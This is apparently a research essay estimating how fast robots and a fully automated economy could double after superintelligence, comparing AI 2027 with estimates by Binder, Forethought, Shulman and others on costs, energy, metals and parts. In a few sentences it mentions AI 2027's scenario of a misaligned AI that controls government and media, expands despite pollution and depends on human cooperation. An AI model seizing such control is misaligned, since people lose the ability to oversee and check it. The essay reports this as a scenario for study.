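Others have made similar calculations. The last column below applies the same formula to their figures.

| Estimate | Price of the machine | Earnings per year | Payback time | Doubling time of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, robot | $30,000 | $263,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
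| Forethought, robot | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robot | $100,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| Carl Shulman, AI chip | $30,000 | $876,000 | 12.5 days | 9 days |

The third row is from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). This is apparently the treatment of the subject that AI 2027 says it "basically" agrees with. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a robot can work five times as many hours as someone earning $50,000 a year, and subtract $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other running costs.

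All three robots earn about the same, so the difference in payback time, from four weeks to almost four months, comes almost entirely from their prices. Binder expects prices in the tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many robots as cars. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. The six-week payback therefore applies to an industry that already mass-produces capable robots.

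These calculations also assume that robots rarely break down. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one contributor describes a company whose robots already worked well. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. The contributor suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that profits were low. Robots that could repair one another would remove some of these costs, but somebody would first have to develop them.

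A short payback time is good evidence that investors would want to build robots as fast as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that outside money could make the stock of robots grow faster than the robots' earnings would allow, until the market was saturated. With outside money, growth would depend on how quickly the robots could be built, which the payback time doesn't measure.

### Why wages are a poor guide

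The wage that a robot replaces depends on how scarce workers are. Benjamin Todd's figures in *How quickly could robots scale up* show how much this matters. He starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000, of which factories make perhaps 10,000 a year. He assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it has for solar panels. (Estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%.) A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the cost would fall to

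$100,000 × 0.8^10 = about $10,700

Todd expects such robots to cost less than $1 an hour to operate.

A $10,000 robot working around the clock at $30 an hour would earn back its price in two weeks. But its owner couldn't charge that for long if other owners had robots that cost less than $1 an hour. If competition lowered the price to $1 an hour, the robot would take 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months, to do so, even before paying for electricity and repairs. It could still do just as much work towards building another robot. Wages might hold up for several years, because billions of people do physical work, but they would eventually fall. The payback time would then lengthen even if robots were reproducing as fast as ever.

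A robot also needs somewhere to work, tools and a supply of electricity. Suppose this equipment costs $300,000 per robot, and that the $263,000 a year in Binder's example is what the robot and its equipment earn together. The payback time for both is then 15 months, and reinvesting all the earnings doubles the stock of robots and equipment in about ten months. The robot's price now matters little, since cutting it from $30,000 to nothing would shorten the doubling time by only about a month.

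Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced many of these estimates, distinguished financial from physical returns on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He said a good factory worker's job, done around the clock, might be worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in months. He then considered what it would take to double all the robots, factories and supporting equipment.

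Fast growth raises the cost of buildings and equipment per robot. A company that uses a factory for ten years can spread its cost over ten years of production. If the whole system has to double in one year, that year's production has to cover the cost of an entire new factory, so this part of the cost rises about tenfold. The new factory's output in later years comes too late to help pay for the first doubling.

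Shulman expects a tenfold fall in other costs to make up for this. He thinks mass production, better designs and no longer paying people to think could achieve it. On that basis, he expects a doubling time of less than a year at first, and then months. At Todd's rate of a 20% fall in costs per doubling of production, costs would fall tenfold only after production had grown about a thousandfold. Converted car factories could provide that growth before robots had to build many factories of their own. Shulman calculates that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it produced the same weight of robots as it now does of cars.

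Forethought estimates a longer doubling time. If the number of robots doubled every five months, companies would have to build factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which would be very expensive even if it were possible. With a doubling time of two years, the yearly cost of factories would rise only fivefold. A robot earning $240,000 a year would bring in $480,000 in two years, almost five times its $100,000 price. Factories account for only part of that price, so the fivefold rise looks affordable. Forethought then shortens its estimate to about a year, because AI could replace the human thinking that goes into making robots, which is perhaps half their cost. It has less confidence in this estimate than in its comparison of factory values.

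Chips have the same problem. In a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman uses the chipmaker TSMC as an example. In 2022, TSMC had about $70 billion in revenue and owned about $100 billion in plant and equipment. To buy a second set out of one year's sales, it would have had to charge nearly two and a half times as much for its chips. Shulman thinks buyers could afford this if a chip could do skilled work worth $100 an hour, since a $30,000 chip would then pay for itself in 300 hours.

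In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Todd estimates that production could reach a billion robots a year within five years. Starting from 10,000 a year, that is a hundred-thousandfold rise, so yearly output would double about every three and a half months. Most of the increase would come from converting existing car factories, so it doesn't depend on robots reproducing themselves, but it would stop when there were no factories left to convert.

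In a comment on Todd's article, Kokotajlo guessed that robot makers might produce a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. AI 2027, published three months later with Kokotajlo as lead author, gives a much lower figure of 12 million a year for robots of all kinds at about the same stage.

### What it takes to copy an economy

The best way to include the suppliers is to count what every industry needs from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies it to American data from 2017, which cover 402 industries. One set of tables records what each industry buys from the others in a year, for example how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses. Another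 records the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. A simplified example with two industries and invented numbers illustrates his method. One industry makes machines, including robots, tools and buildings, and the other supplies materials and energy.

| To produce $1 worth a year | Materials used up | Machines needed |
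|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Materials | $0.20 | $1.50 |

Suppose the machine industry produces $100 billion worth a year. It uses up $40 billion worth of materials. The materials industry also uses up a fifth of its own output, so it has to produce $50 billion worth altogether. The first industry needs $50 billion worth of machines and the second $75 billion, which makes $125 billion. If a tenth of them wear out each year, $12.5 billion of the new machines replace old ones and $87.5 billion add to the stock. The stock grows at a rate of

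87.5 / 125 = 70% a year

If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the stock doubles in 0.693 / 0.7 years, or about 12 months. If new machines take six months to install, doubling takes 16 months.

The machine industry's $50 billion worth of equipment produces $100 billion worth of machines a year, so someone who looked only at that industry would mistakenly expect it to double in a little over four months. The factory-weight argument has the same flaw because it looks at a car plant alone.

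With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Data from other advanced economies give similar results. Allowing for construction time, the doubling time is longer but still well under two years. If the economy also stopped using fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one at today's production costs. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it all, the economy would double every 20 months.

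Automated industry can grow this fast mainly because it no longer runs short of workers, so it can usefully reinvest nearly all its output. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines.

This is the strongest of the arguments for a doubling time of about a year, since it includes the suppliers and needs no new science. It also depends much less on the price of robots than the payback argument does, where a robot that costs ten times as much takes ten times as long to pay for itself. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, because they make up a small share of everything the economy has to build.

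However, the calculation assumes that robots can do all the work, which is the hardest part of the problem. Binder replies that production could still grow a lot if a few tasks needed people. If people had to do one task in twenty and robots did the rest, production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of human workers. But people would have to move into the remaining jobs and learn them, which could take longer than a doubling if the jobs were highly skilled.

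The assumption that production methods stay as they were in 2017 is probably too cautious. Those methods suit human workers, and producers in a robot economy would look for better ones. Binder also omits the savings from mass production. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out.

The one-year figure describes an economy that has already adapted to making machines, and adapting would take longer. Binder also modelled that transition, grouping industries into 71 sectors. If AI that could do all human work arrived today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

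Binder's model reaches a similar output to AI 2027's million robots a month, but takes a few years rather than one. AI 2027 includes superintelligence and new technology, which Binder's model leaves out, and these have to account for the extra speed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a slower estimate based on how long new power stations and high-tech factories usually take to build, which is one to three years. If automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on doing so, the total would grow by 75% every two years and double about every two and a half years. They expect economic and military competition to push builders to work faster than that.

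### How the doubling time could fall to weeks

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace them, and factories full of robots can build everything they need, including more robots and factories. Many of the early robots may be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but Forethought expects factories to switch to more specialised machines. It estimates that the doubling time will be about a year when this stage begins, although one of its appendices gives "a few years". The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things to order.

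Forethought expects robots to multiply faster as they get easier to make. If better technology halved the effort of building a robot, the same number of robots could build twice as many new ones, and the growth rate would double. To estimate how soon this might happen, Forethought looks at how many times production had to double in other industries before costs halved. Hardware industries needed one to 2.5 doublings, energy and farming two to ten, and the economy as a whole about three. Todd's figure of a 20% fall in costs per doubling also implies about three. For robots, Forethought considers one to five doublings likely.

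The next table shows how long it would take for the doubling time of a stock of robots to fall from one year to six and a half weeks, which is an eighth of a year.

| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | Time until the stock doubles in 6.5 weeks | Growth of the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8 times |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 5 | 8.75 years | about 33,000 times |

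AI 2027's description of 2030 requires a doubling time of about five to ten weeks through most of 2029, but its zones start only in the middle of 2028. They would reach that doubling time in early 2030 at Forethought's fastest rate of improvement, and in late 2033 at the middle rate. Experience in other industries therefore suggests that growth would speed up, but later than the scenario requires.

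Superintelligent AI might improve robots much faster than past engineers improved solar panels, but better hardware spreads slowly. Shulman notes that better software can run on every existing chip at once, while a new chip design doesn't improve chips already made. Similarly, a better control program could improve every robot overnight, but a robot design that is easier to build helps only as fast as factories can change their production lines.

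Shulman's later interview includes an even faster estimate for solar power. In less than a year, the best solar panels already produce as much energy as was used to make them, and some thin-film panels in sunny deserts do so in about eight months. Building the panel factories quickly would take extra energy. But the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, and Shulman expects AI to deliver roughly another tenfold improvement. He thinks energy production could then double in about a month. The argument starts from measured data, but the one-month doubling depends on an improvement that nobody has made yet.

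Forethought's case for nanotechnology is that small things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large animals, partly because a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in materials faster for its weight. Once engineers could no longer make large machines reproduce faster, they would have a reason to design smaller ones.

Forethought also estimates how many robots the Earth could support. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and each needed as much power as a human body, about 100 trillion humanoids could run at once. Factories have made fewer than 100,000 so far, so the number could grow a billionfold. Extending the cost trends over that range gives a final doubling time of a few days with slow improvement, a few hours with average improvement, and less than a second with the fastest improvement.

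A population of robots can't double in less than a second, so the trends must break down well before that point. The calculation shows room for a great deal of improvement, but not where the improvement would stop. Forethought instead uses biology to suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, but gives no date for reaching it.

### What biology proves

Living things reproduce themselves from simple materials, and many do it much faster than factories could. These are doubling times for populations in ideal conditions:

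| Organism | Doubling time | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | under 10 minutes | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| The fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight | about 12 hours to a day | 80,000 Hours and Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | under 2 days | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| Fruit flies | under a week | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | Forethought |

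*AI 2027* suggests an eventual doubling time of a few weeks, based on plants and insects. It describes an imaginary alga that doubles twice a day and would cover the oceans in two months. Other organisms would turn the alga into useful products for floating factories.

The two months are consistent with that growth rate. The oceans cover about 360 trillion square metres. Starting from one cell that covers a square a hundredth of a millimetre across, a population would cover them after about 82 doublings, or 41 days. This assumes that the cells always have enough nutrients, but a real population grows at its maximum rate only while its surroundings can supply it.

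These examples show that fast self-reproduction is physically possible, even for complex things. A fruit fly has a brain, a digestive system, legs and wings, and a population of them can still double within a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that engineers could plan ahead in a way that evolution can't. A species can't accept a disadvantage for many generations to build something that will let its descendants multiply faster.

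The speed at which fruit flies reproduce doesn't prove that anyone could soon design machines that reproduce as quickly. No engineer has built a machine that gathers raw materials and makes a complete copy of itself. Machines in a robot economy would also have to make things like steel, chips and rockets, while fruit flies make only more fruit flies. Forethought acknowledges that flies may be too weak and too simple to rebuild an economy, and so offers rats as a more cautious comparison, though rats can't make steel either.

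In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, also pointed out that larger and more complicated organisms generally reproduce more slowly, so a modern economy, which is extremely complicated, might take years to copy itself. Shulman agreed that the trend is real, but put much of it down to the difficulty of finding food. When breeders gave chickens as much food as they could eat, they produced birds that in six weeks grow far larger than a wild adult. Humans also spend years learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied straight into a new robot.

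The point about learning is good, since a robot would need no childhood. The comparison with chickens is less convincing, because chickens grow quickly on feed that farms elsewhere produce, much as AI 2027's zones grow quickly by buying from the human economy. A robot economy without outside suppliers would also have to produce its own inputs. Growing to full size is also only part of reproduction.

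### How the estimates compare

The estimates of about a year come from different methods, but they aren't fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and another researcher with suggesting its comparison of factory values, and Todd writes that his estimates contain "nothing too new" for people who have followed Shulman. All of the estimates also assume that robots can already do everything a worker can. If that assumption holds and there has been time to build a balanced set of industries, they support AI 2027's figure of about a year for a fully autonomous economy, but none of them supports a doubling time of a few weeks by 2029.

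| Argument | What doubles | Implied doubling time | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory weight (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | The robot economy | Under a year | A plant that assembles cars from bought-in parts can stand for a whole economy |
| Factory value (Forethought) | The stock of robots and other machines | A year or less | AI management makes factories double two to four times as fast |
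| Robot payback (Binder's example, fully reinvested) | The stock of robots | About 4 weeks | Wages stay at $30 an hour, and robots need no new buildings, tools or power stations |
| Payback including new factories (Shulman) | Robots, factories and equipment | Under a year, then months | Other costs fall about tenfold |
| Building times (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | The stock of automated factories | 2.5 years | Automated factories can replace themselves within two years |
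| Input-output analysis (Binder) | Physical output of the automated economy | 1 to 2 years | Robots can do all the work in every industry |
| Converted car factories (Todd) | Yearly output of robots | About 3.5 months, for up to five years | Robots are similar enough to cars for the same factories to make them |
| Cheaper robots, then nanotechnology (Forethought) | The stock of robots | Falls from a year to weeks or days | Costs keep falling over a huge increase in numbers, for every kind of machine involved |
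| Plants, insects and bacteria (*AI 2027* and others) | A population of organisms | Minutes to weeks | Engineers can design machines that reproduce as fast and also make everything an economy needs |

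## Would energy, raw materials or parts run short?

By the time the robot economy in *AI 2027* outgrows human mines and power stations, it has its own mining machines and solar panels. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't think it would run out of raw materials. They imagine robots strip-mining the seabed for rare minerals, new and more efficient chemical processes for turning ore into metal, and possibly fusion power. They are probably right about the economy's first several doublings. But parts for robots are likely to run short long before metals do, and once robots are plentiful, the energy supply would probably limit how fast they could multiply.

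### Twelve million robots a year, doubled ten times

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If each one weighs 70 kg and uses an average of 500 W around the clock, a year's robots contain 840,000 tonnes of material and need 6 GW of power, as much as OpenBrain's datacentres use in 2026 in the scenario.

Suppose also that each robot contains 5 kg of copper and 3 kg of rare-earth magnets, which make electric motors small and strong. About a third of a magnet's weight is rare earths, so each robot needs roughly a kilogram of rare-earth oxide. The world now produces about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel, 23 million tonnes of copper and 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide a year, and its power stations generate an average of about 3.5 TW. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles setting out Binder's full growth calculations, cites the US Geological Survey for the copper and rare-earth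 production figures.

The table compares each year's robots with today's world output. The steel column assumes that they contain nothing but steel.

| Doublings | Robots made in the year | Steel | Copper | Rare earths | Electricity to run them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 million | 0.04% | 0.3% | 3% | 6 GW (0.2%) |
| 3 | 96 million | 0.4% | 2% | 25% | 48 GW (1.4%) |
| 5 | 384 million | 1.4% | 8% | 98% | 192 GW (5%) |
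| 7 | 1.5 billion | 6% | 33% | 4 times | 768 GW (22%) |
| 10 | 12.3 billion | 45% | 2.7 times | 31 times | 6.1 TW (1.8 times) |

Ten doublings multiply everything by about a thousand. They would take until the end of 2038 if output doubled every year, or until spring 2035 if it doubled every 7.6 months. Factories would then be making more robots in a year than there are people. The robots from earlier years, if they all still worked, would together use about as much electricity as the ones made that year.

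These figures leave out most of what a robot economy needs. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates, robots make up only 1.4% of output, while construction accounts for 19.5%, machinery for 17.1% and basic metals for 6.7%. At $30,000 each, 12 million robots are worth $360 billion. If that is 1.4% of output, the whole economy produces about $26 trillion a year, roughly half of what all American businesses sell, including sales to one another. Such an economy would need far more than 6 GW, and it would run into shortages several doublings sooner than the table suggests. The zones in AI 2027 can't have built all this by the end of 2028, so human suppliers must still be doing most of the work.

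Chips add to the demand for electricity. Binder assumes that a server drawing 12 kW can do about as much computing as 30 human brains, which works out at 400 W per robot, nearly as much as the body uses. Estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of ten thousand, though, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Smelting aluminium also uses about 15 MWh of electricity per tonne, so 70 kg of it takes as much as the robot would use in three months.

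### The first shortage would be of gearboxes

A small electric motor spins fast but with little force. A precision reducer, the gearbox between the motor and the joint, trades speed for enough force to lift a leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière counted the parts in a fairly cheap humanoid and compared them with what the world's factories make in a year. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Each humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids.

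| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year that existing supply could equip |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for load-bearing joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | Gears for joints such as elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | Measure twisting force | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million |
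| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong straight push | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws or lead screws | Do the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | Coordinate the motors | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4.5 million |

These ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire world supply. Other industries would still use some of it, so the real limits are lower. On the other hand, manufacturers publish little about their output of screws, sensors and motors, and Denain and Rivière think their own estimates of it are probably too low. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that robot production could grow a hundredfold without straining the supply.

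If all the robots in AI 2027 were humanoids of this design, building 12 million a year would take 72 million planetary reducers, 24 times present output. But the scenario also counts vehicles, drones and fixed machines, many of which need few or no precision reducers. If one robot in ten were a humanoid, the humanoids would need only 2.4 times present output.

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing expansion plans. After a demand shock, they think it could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers must be machined to within micrometres, which is less demanding than the nanometre precision of chipmaking and doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and accepting low profits. They work close to the companies that assemble the robots, so they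 can test and change a design quickly.

More dexterous robots would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand. If other companies copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and they would be much smaller than most suppliers can make now. But a robot that carries boxes doesn't need such hands, and the company Physical Intelligence has shown that a simple gripper can do precise work with good software.

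Superintelligent AI could probably relieve this shortage fairly quickly. Car factories already produce gears in huge numbers, including planetary gears for automatic gearboxes, though robots need finer tolerances. AI might also design a robot that uses larger motors and simpler gears. Either solution would take time, because someone has to make the grinding machines, test the gears for wear and change the production line. Even a six-month delay matters in a scenario that reaches a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence, though it would matter very little by the fifth doubling.

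### Opening mines and connecting power

A new mine commonly takes ten to twenty years to go from discovery to first production. Most of that time goes on exploration, studies, permits and raising money, and construction usually takes a few years. AI could avoid much of the early work by choosing deposits that are already mapped but undeveloped. Governments that waive rules in the zones could also waive mining permits. If construction then took three years and AI did it five times faster, a mine could open in about seven months. The fivefold figure is no better established for mines than for car factories, and mines are often in remote places that first need roads, water and power.

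The zones wouldn't need new mines immediately. At 12 million robots a year, the robots themselves would use well under 1% of the world's copper, and AI could also expand existing mines or outbid other buyers. New mines would become necessary when the robot economy approached the size of the human one, because people have built up their stock of copper over more than a century. They have mined about 800 million tonnes, and nearly all of it is still in use. Mining that much again would take 35 years at the present rate. To do it in one year, mines would have to produce 35 times as much as they do now, so AI would have to start opening new ones well before the robot economy needed the metal.

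Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the young robot economy to take apart what people have already built. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests how much this would help the American economy shift to rapid growth. Even if the economy could recover an unrealistically large share of the value of old buildings and machines, electricity production would double only a few months sooner. Most existing equipment makes things people still need, and much of the other capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Binder assumed living standards would stay at least as high as now. A misaligned AI might not care about that, but in *AI 2027*'s race ending it can't let people get poorer while it still depends on their cooperation.

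In Binder's model, electricity expands more slowly than any other important industry. Factories can double their output of machinery and metals within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Power stations already supply the whole economy, so there is less spare production to redirect, and new stations need a lot of equipment per unit of output.

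Getting power to a factory can take longer than building the factory. New American power plants have recently taken around five years from applying for a grid connection to supplying electricity, and buyers often wait two years or more for a large transformer. Datacentres are already straining the power system. Scientific American reports that some utilities are building power plants for single datacentre projects, and that datacentres use 21% of Ireland's electricity. A zone could avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating its own power on site, but it would still need transformers and turbines.

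### How fast solar panels can pay for themselves

Once the robot economy has to build its own power supply, the energy payback time limits how fast it can grow. Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, each panel would need ten days to supply the energy for another.

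As with the robots that buy more robots, the shortest possible doubling time is about 0.69 times the payback time. Today's silicon panels have an energy payback time of about a year, so they could double in a little over eight months if all their energy went into making more panels. A robot economy would need energy for many other things, and if half went to those, doubling would take about 17 months.

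That is a problem for AI 2027's later dates. A doubling time of 7.6 months is slightly shorter than today's panels allow, and the zones could sustain it for only a few doublings by drawing on human power stations. The description of early 2030 requires a doubling time of five to ten weeks. That would need an energy payback time of no more than 7 to 14 weeks, even if no energy went to anything else.

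Fossil fuels would allow faster growth at first, so a planner in a hurry would have a strong reason to burn gas and coal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two fully automated economies that use existing production methods, run their factories around the clock and build nothing that serves only human workers. The one that uses fossil fuels doubles in about seven months, while the one that runs entirely on solar power takes about 17 months.

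Oil couldn't support this growth for long. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable. Binder estimates that enough is left to about double the present stock of buildings and machines, but not to multiply it by five. Gas would last until the stock reached about eight to ten times its present size. There is far more coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

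Better panels could raise the limit a great deal. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors. Binder therefore designed a system whose parts last one year, with very thin layers of light-absorbing material, batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 km long. Each watt of average output takes 0.90 MJ to build, and a watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day. The payback time is

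0.90 / 0.0864 = 10.4 days

With storage, the payback time is about four days if the panels are next to the factory and four weeks if they are 3,000 km away, because long power lines use a lot of metal.

The smelters, factories and vehicles that make the system also take energy to build. As with the cost of robot factories, fast growth leaves little time to recover that energy, so each panel has to supply a larger share of it. After including this energy and the time needed to build the factories, Binder gets a shortest doubling time of 16 days. With different power-line lengths, with or without storage, the doubling time ranges from ten days to a month, even with a 12-day delay at every step of the supply chain.

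| Power supply | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon panels today | about 1 year | 8 months |
| AI 2027's description of early 2030 | 7–14 weeks needed | 5–10 weeks |
| Binder's short-lived solar system | 10 days | 16 days, including factories and delays |

This design is the best evidence that energy wouldn't rule out doubling in weeks, but it exists only on paper. It depends on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet produces at scale, and nobody has built even a small version of the design that makes its own replacement. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for more engineering studies of what AI could build, and could find only this one public example.

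Binder calculates that even if energy were free, an economy with today's methods would take about five and a half months to double. Machine tools and steelworks would be the slowest to reproduce. AI 2027's growth in 2029 therefore needs large improvements in ordinary heavy industry as well as in solar panels. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, because they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

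### Worse ore and scarcer metals

As miners use up the best deposits, they have to dig up more rock to get the same amount of metal. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 but only about 0.5% now, so a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of rock. Binder assumes the equipment needed per tonne of copper rises in proportion to the amount of rock. On that assumption, copper mining would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper if the world economy doubled, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold.

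This would barely slow growth, because mining metal is a small part of the economy and iron remains abundant. Binder finds that realistic increases for all the main metals would lengthen the doubling time by about a week, which is small compared with the previous section's figure of about a year. Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth much more.

Copper has a more definite limit, though. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming grains that miners can separate out. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Geologists think 5 to 6 billion tonnes of usable copper are left, including undiscovered deposits. If each doubling of the world's buildings and machines also doubled the total amount of copper ever mined, the first three doublings would use 5.6 billion tonnes, which is practically all of it.

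Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and the Earth's crust is about 8% aluminium. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much, so most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those with copper. That is acceptable in a factory pump but inconvenient in a robot's arm, so a planner would probably save the copper for robots.

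Rare earths are harder to replace. Their ores contain a fixed mixture of elements, and only a small part of it is dysprosium, which helps magnets work at high temperatures. To get enough dysprosium, miners may have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and store or discard most of them. That makes dysprosium expensive but doesn't prevent growth. Motors can use iron-based ferrite magnets instead of rare-earth ones, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

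AI 2027's seabed robots are a plausible source of nickel and cobalt, but they wouldn't solve a copper shortage. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific has about 21 billion tonnes of metal-rich lumps on the seabed. They contain some 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the known reserves on land, but only 230 million tonnes of copper, or ten years of present production. No company had mined them commercially by 2025, and Binder thinks the main obstacle is the lack of international rules.

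At 100 TW, about five and a half times the world's present energy use, Binder's short-lived solar panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and a different design might avoid the caesium. At 1,000 TW, tin would run out and the system would need 884 million tonnes of copper, about 90% of today's reserves.

### Pollution and heat

Pollution is the only environmental limit AI 2027 mentions. The robot economy grows "too fast to avoid pollution". This would have provoked resistance earlier, but by 2030 the AI controls the government and the media and gets permission to expand anyway. So pollution would slow growth only if people objected and had the power to stop the expansion. In the slowdown ending, people do have that power, and they might prefer slower growth to dirty air. One commenter on Forethought's research note worried that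 unlimited production would break every planetary boundary, including some nobody has discovered, but suggested that charging producers for the damage could prevent this.

Panels that last only a year would also create a lot of waste. A 100 TW system would contain about 6 million tonnes of lead, which robots would have to recycle or dump every year. Recycling would save ore but take energy and extra factories.

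Heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If fusion or fission plants released 1,000 TW, the extra heat over the Earth's surface would be

1,000 × 10^12 W / (5.1 × 10^14 m²) = about 2 W per square metre

which is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. The world uses about 18 TW now, so this is only about six doublings away. At a doubling time of one year, a robot economy would get there six years after it matched today's energy use. At seven weeks, it would take less than ten months.

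Solar panels cause less of this heating on dark ground, which would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, and more on bright ground. A desert might reflect 30% of the sunlight and a panel 5%. If the panel turns 20% of the light into electricity, each watt of electricity adds about 1.25 W of heat to the planet. On bright snow, which can reflect 80%, it would add nearly 4 W. The AI in AI 2027 covers the icecaps with factories and solar panels, which would be one of the worst places to put them for the climate.

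Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to limit the number of robots on Earth. The 5% of sunlight in its estimate is about 10,000 TW. The power for the robots alone could double nearly 21 times from 6 GW before reaching that limit. This would take about 21 years at one doubling a year, or two to four years at the rates that AI 2027's description of 2030 requires. The limit is too distant to delay the start of growth on Earth, though it could eventually end it. The robot economy could also expand into space, as it does in AI 2027.

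### Could superintelligence find substitutes for everything?

Another commenter on Forethought's note objected that factories can't make more factories "out of thin air", and that energy and raw material prices would soar as soon as demand rose. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that millions of superintelligences would have found new mines and invented ways to exploit them before the old supplies ran short. High prices would also encourage human owners to expand their mines and sell scrap.

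The argument that AI could find substitutes is convincing for most individual materials. Aluminium can replace copper, simpler grippers can replace complicated hands, and solar cells can use different elements. AI would have years to prepare for a copper shortage, since the robots' own demand would be small at first. It would have much less time to prepare for a shortage of reducers in 2028, so it would help less with the early limits, even though they are physically easier to overcome.

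Energy has no substitute, and the scope for using less of it is limited. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that. Decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio. Titanium production has much more room for improvement, but every attempt to replace the present process has failed. Superintelligence might do better with titanium, but it couldn't make iron or aluminium from ore with a tenth of today's energy. It would have to save energy mainly by using less material, as Binder's panels do.

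A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the analyses show that the Earth has enough energy and metal for many doublings, but an explosion would also require robots that can do all the work and permission for them to build.

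## Does robot production so far fit the projected dates?

Humanoid robot production has been doubling roughly every six to eight months. It would have to double about every four months to reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028, as factories do in AI 2027's race ending. But AI 2027's figure includes other kinds of robots too, and the world already makes more than a million robots a month if you count robot vacuums and drones.

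### What factories made in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025, and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | inspection and security |
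| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | car and electronics factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | mostly vacuuming floors |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | various, with a recent surge in military use |

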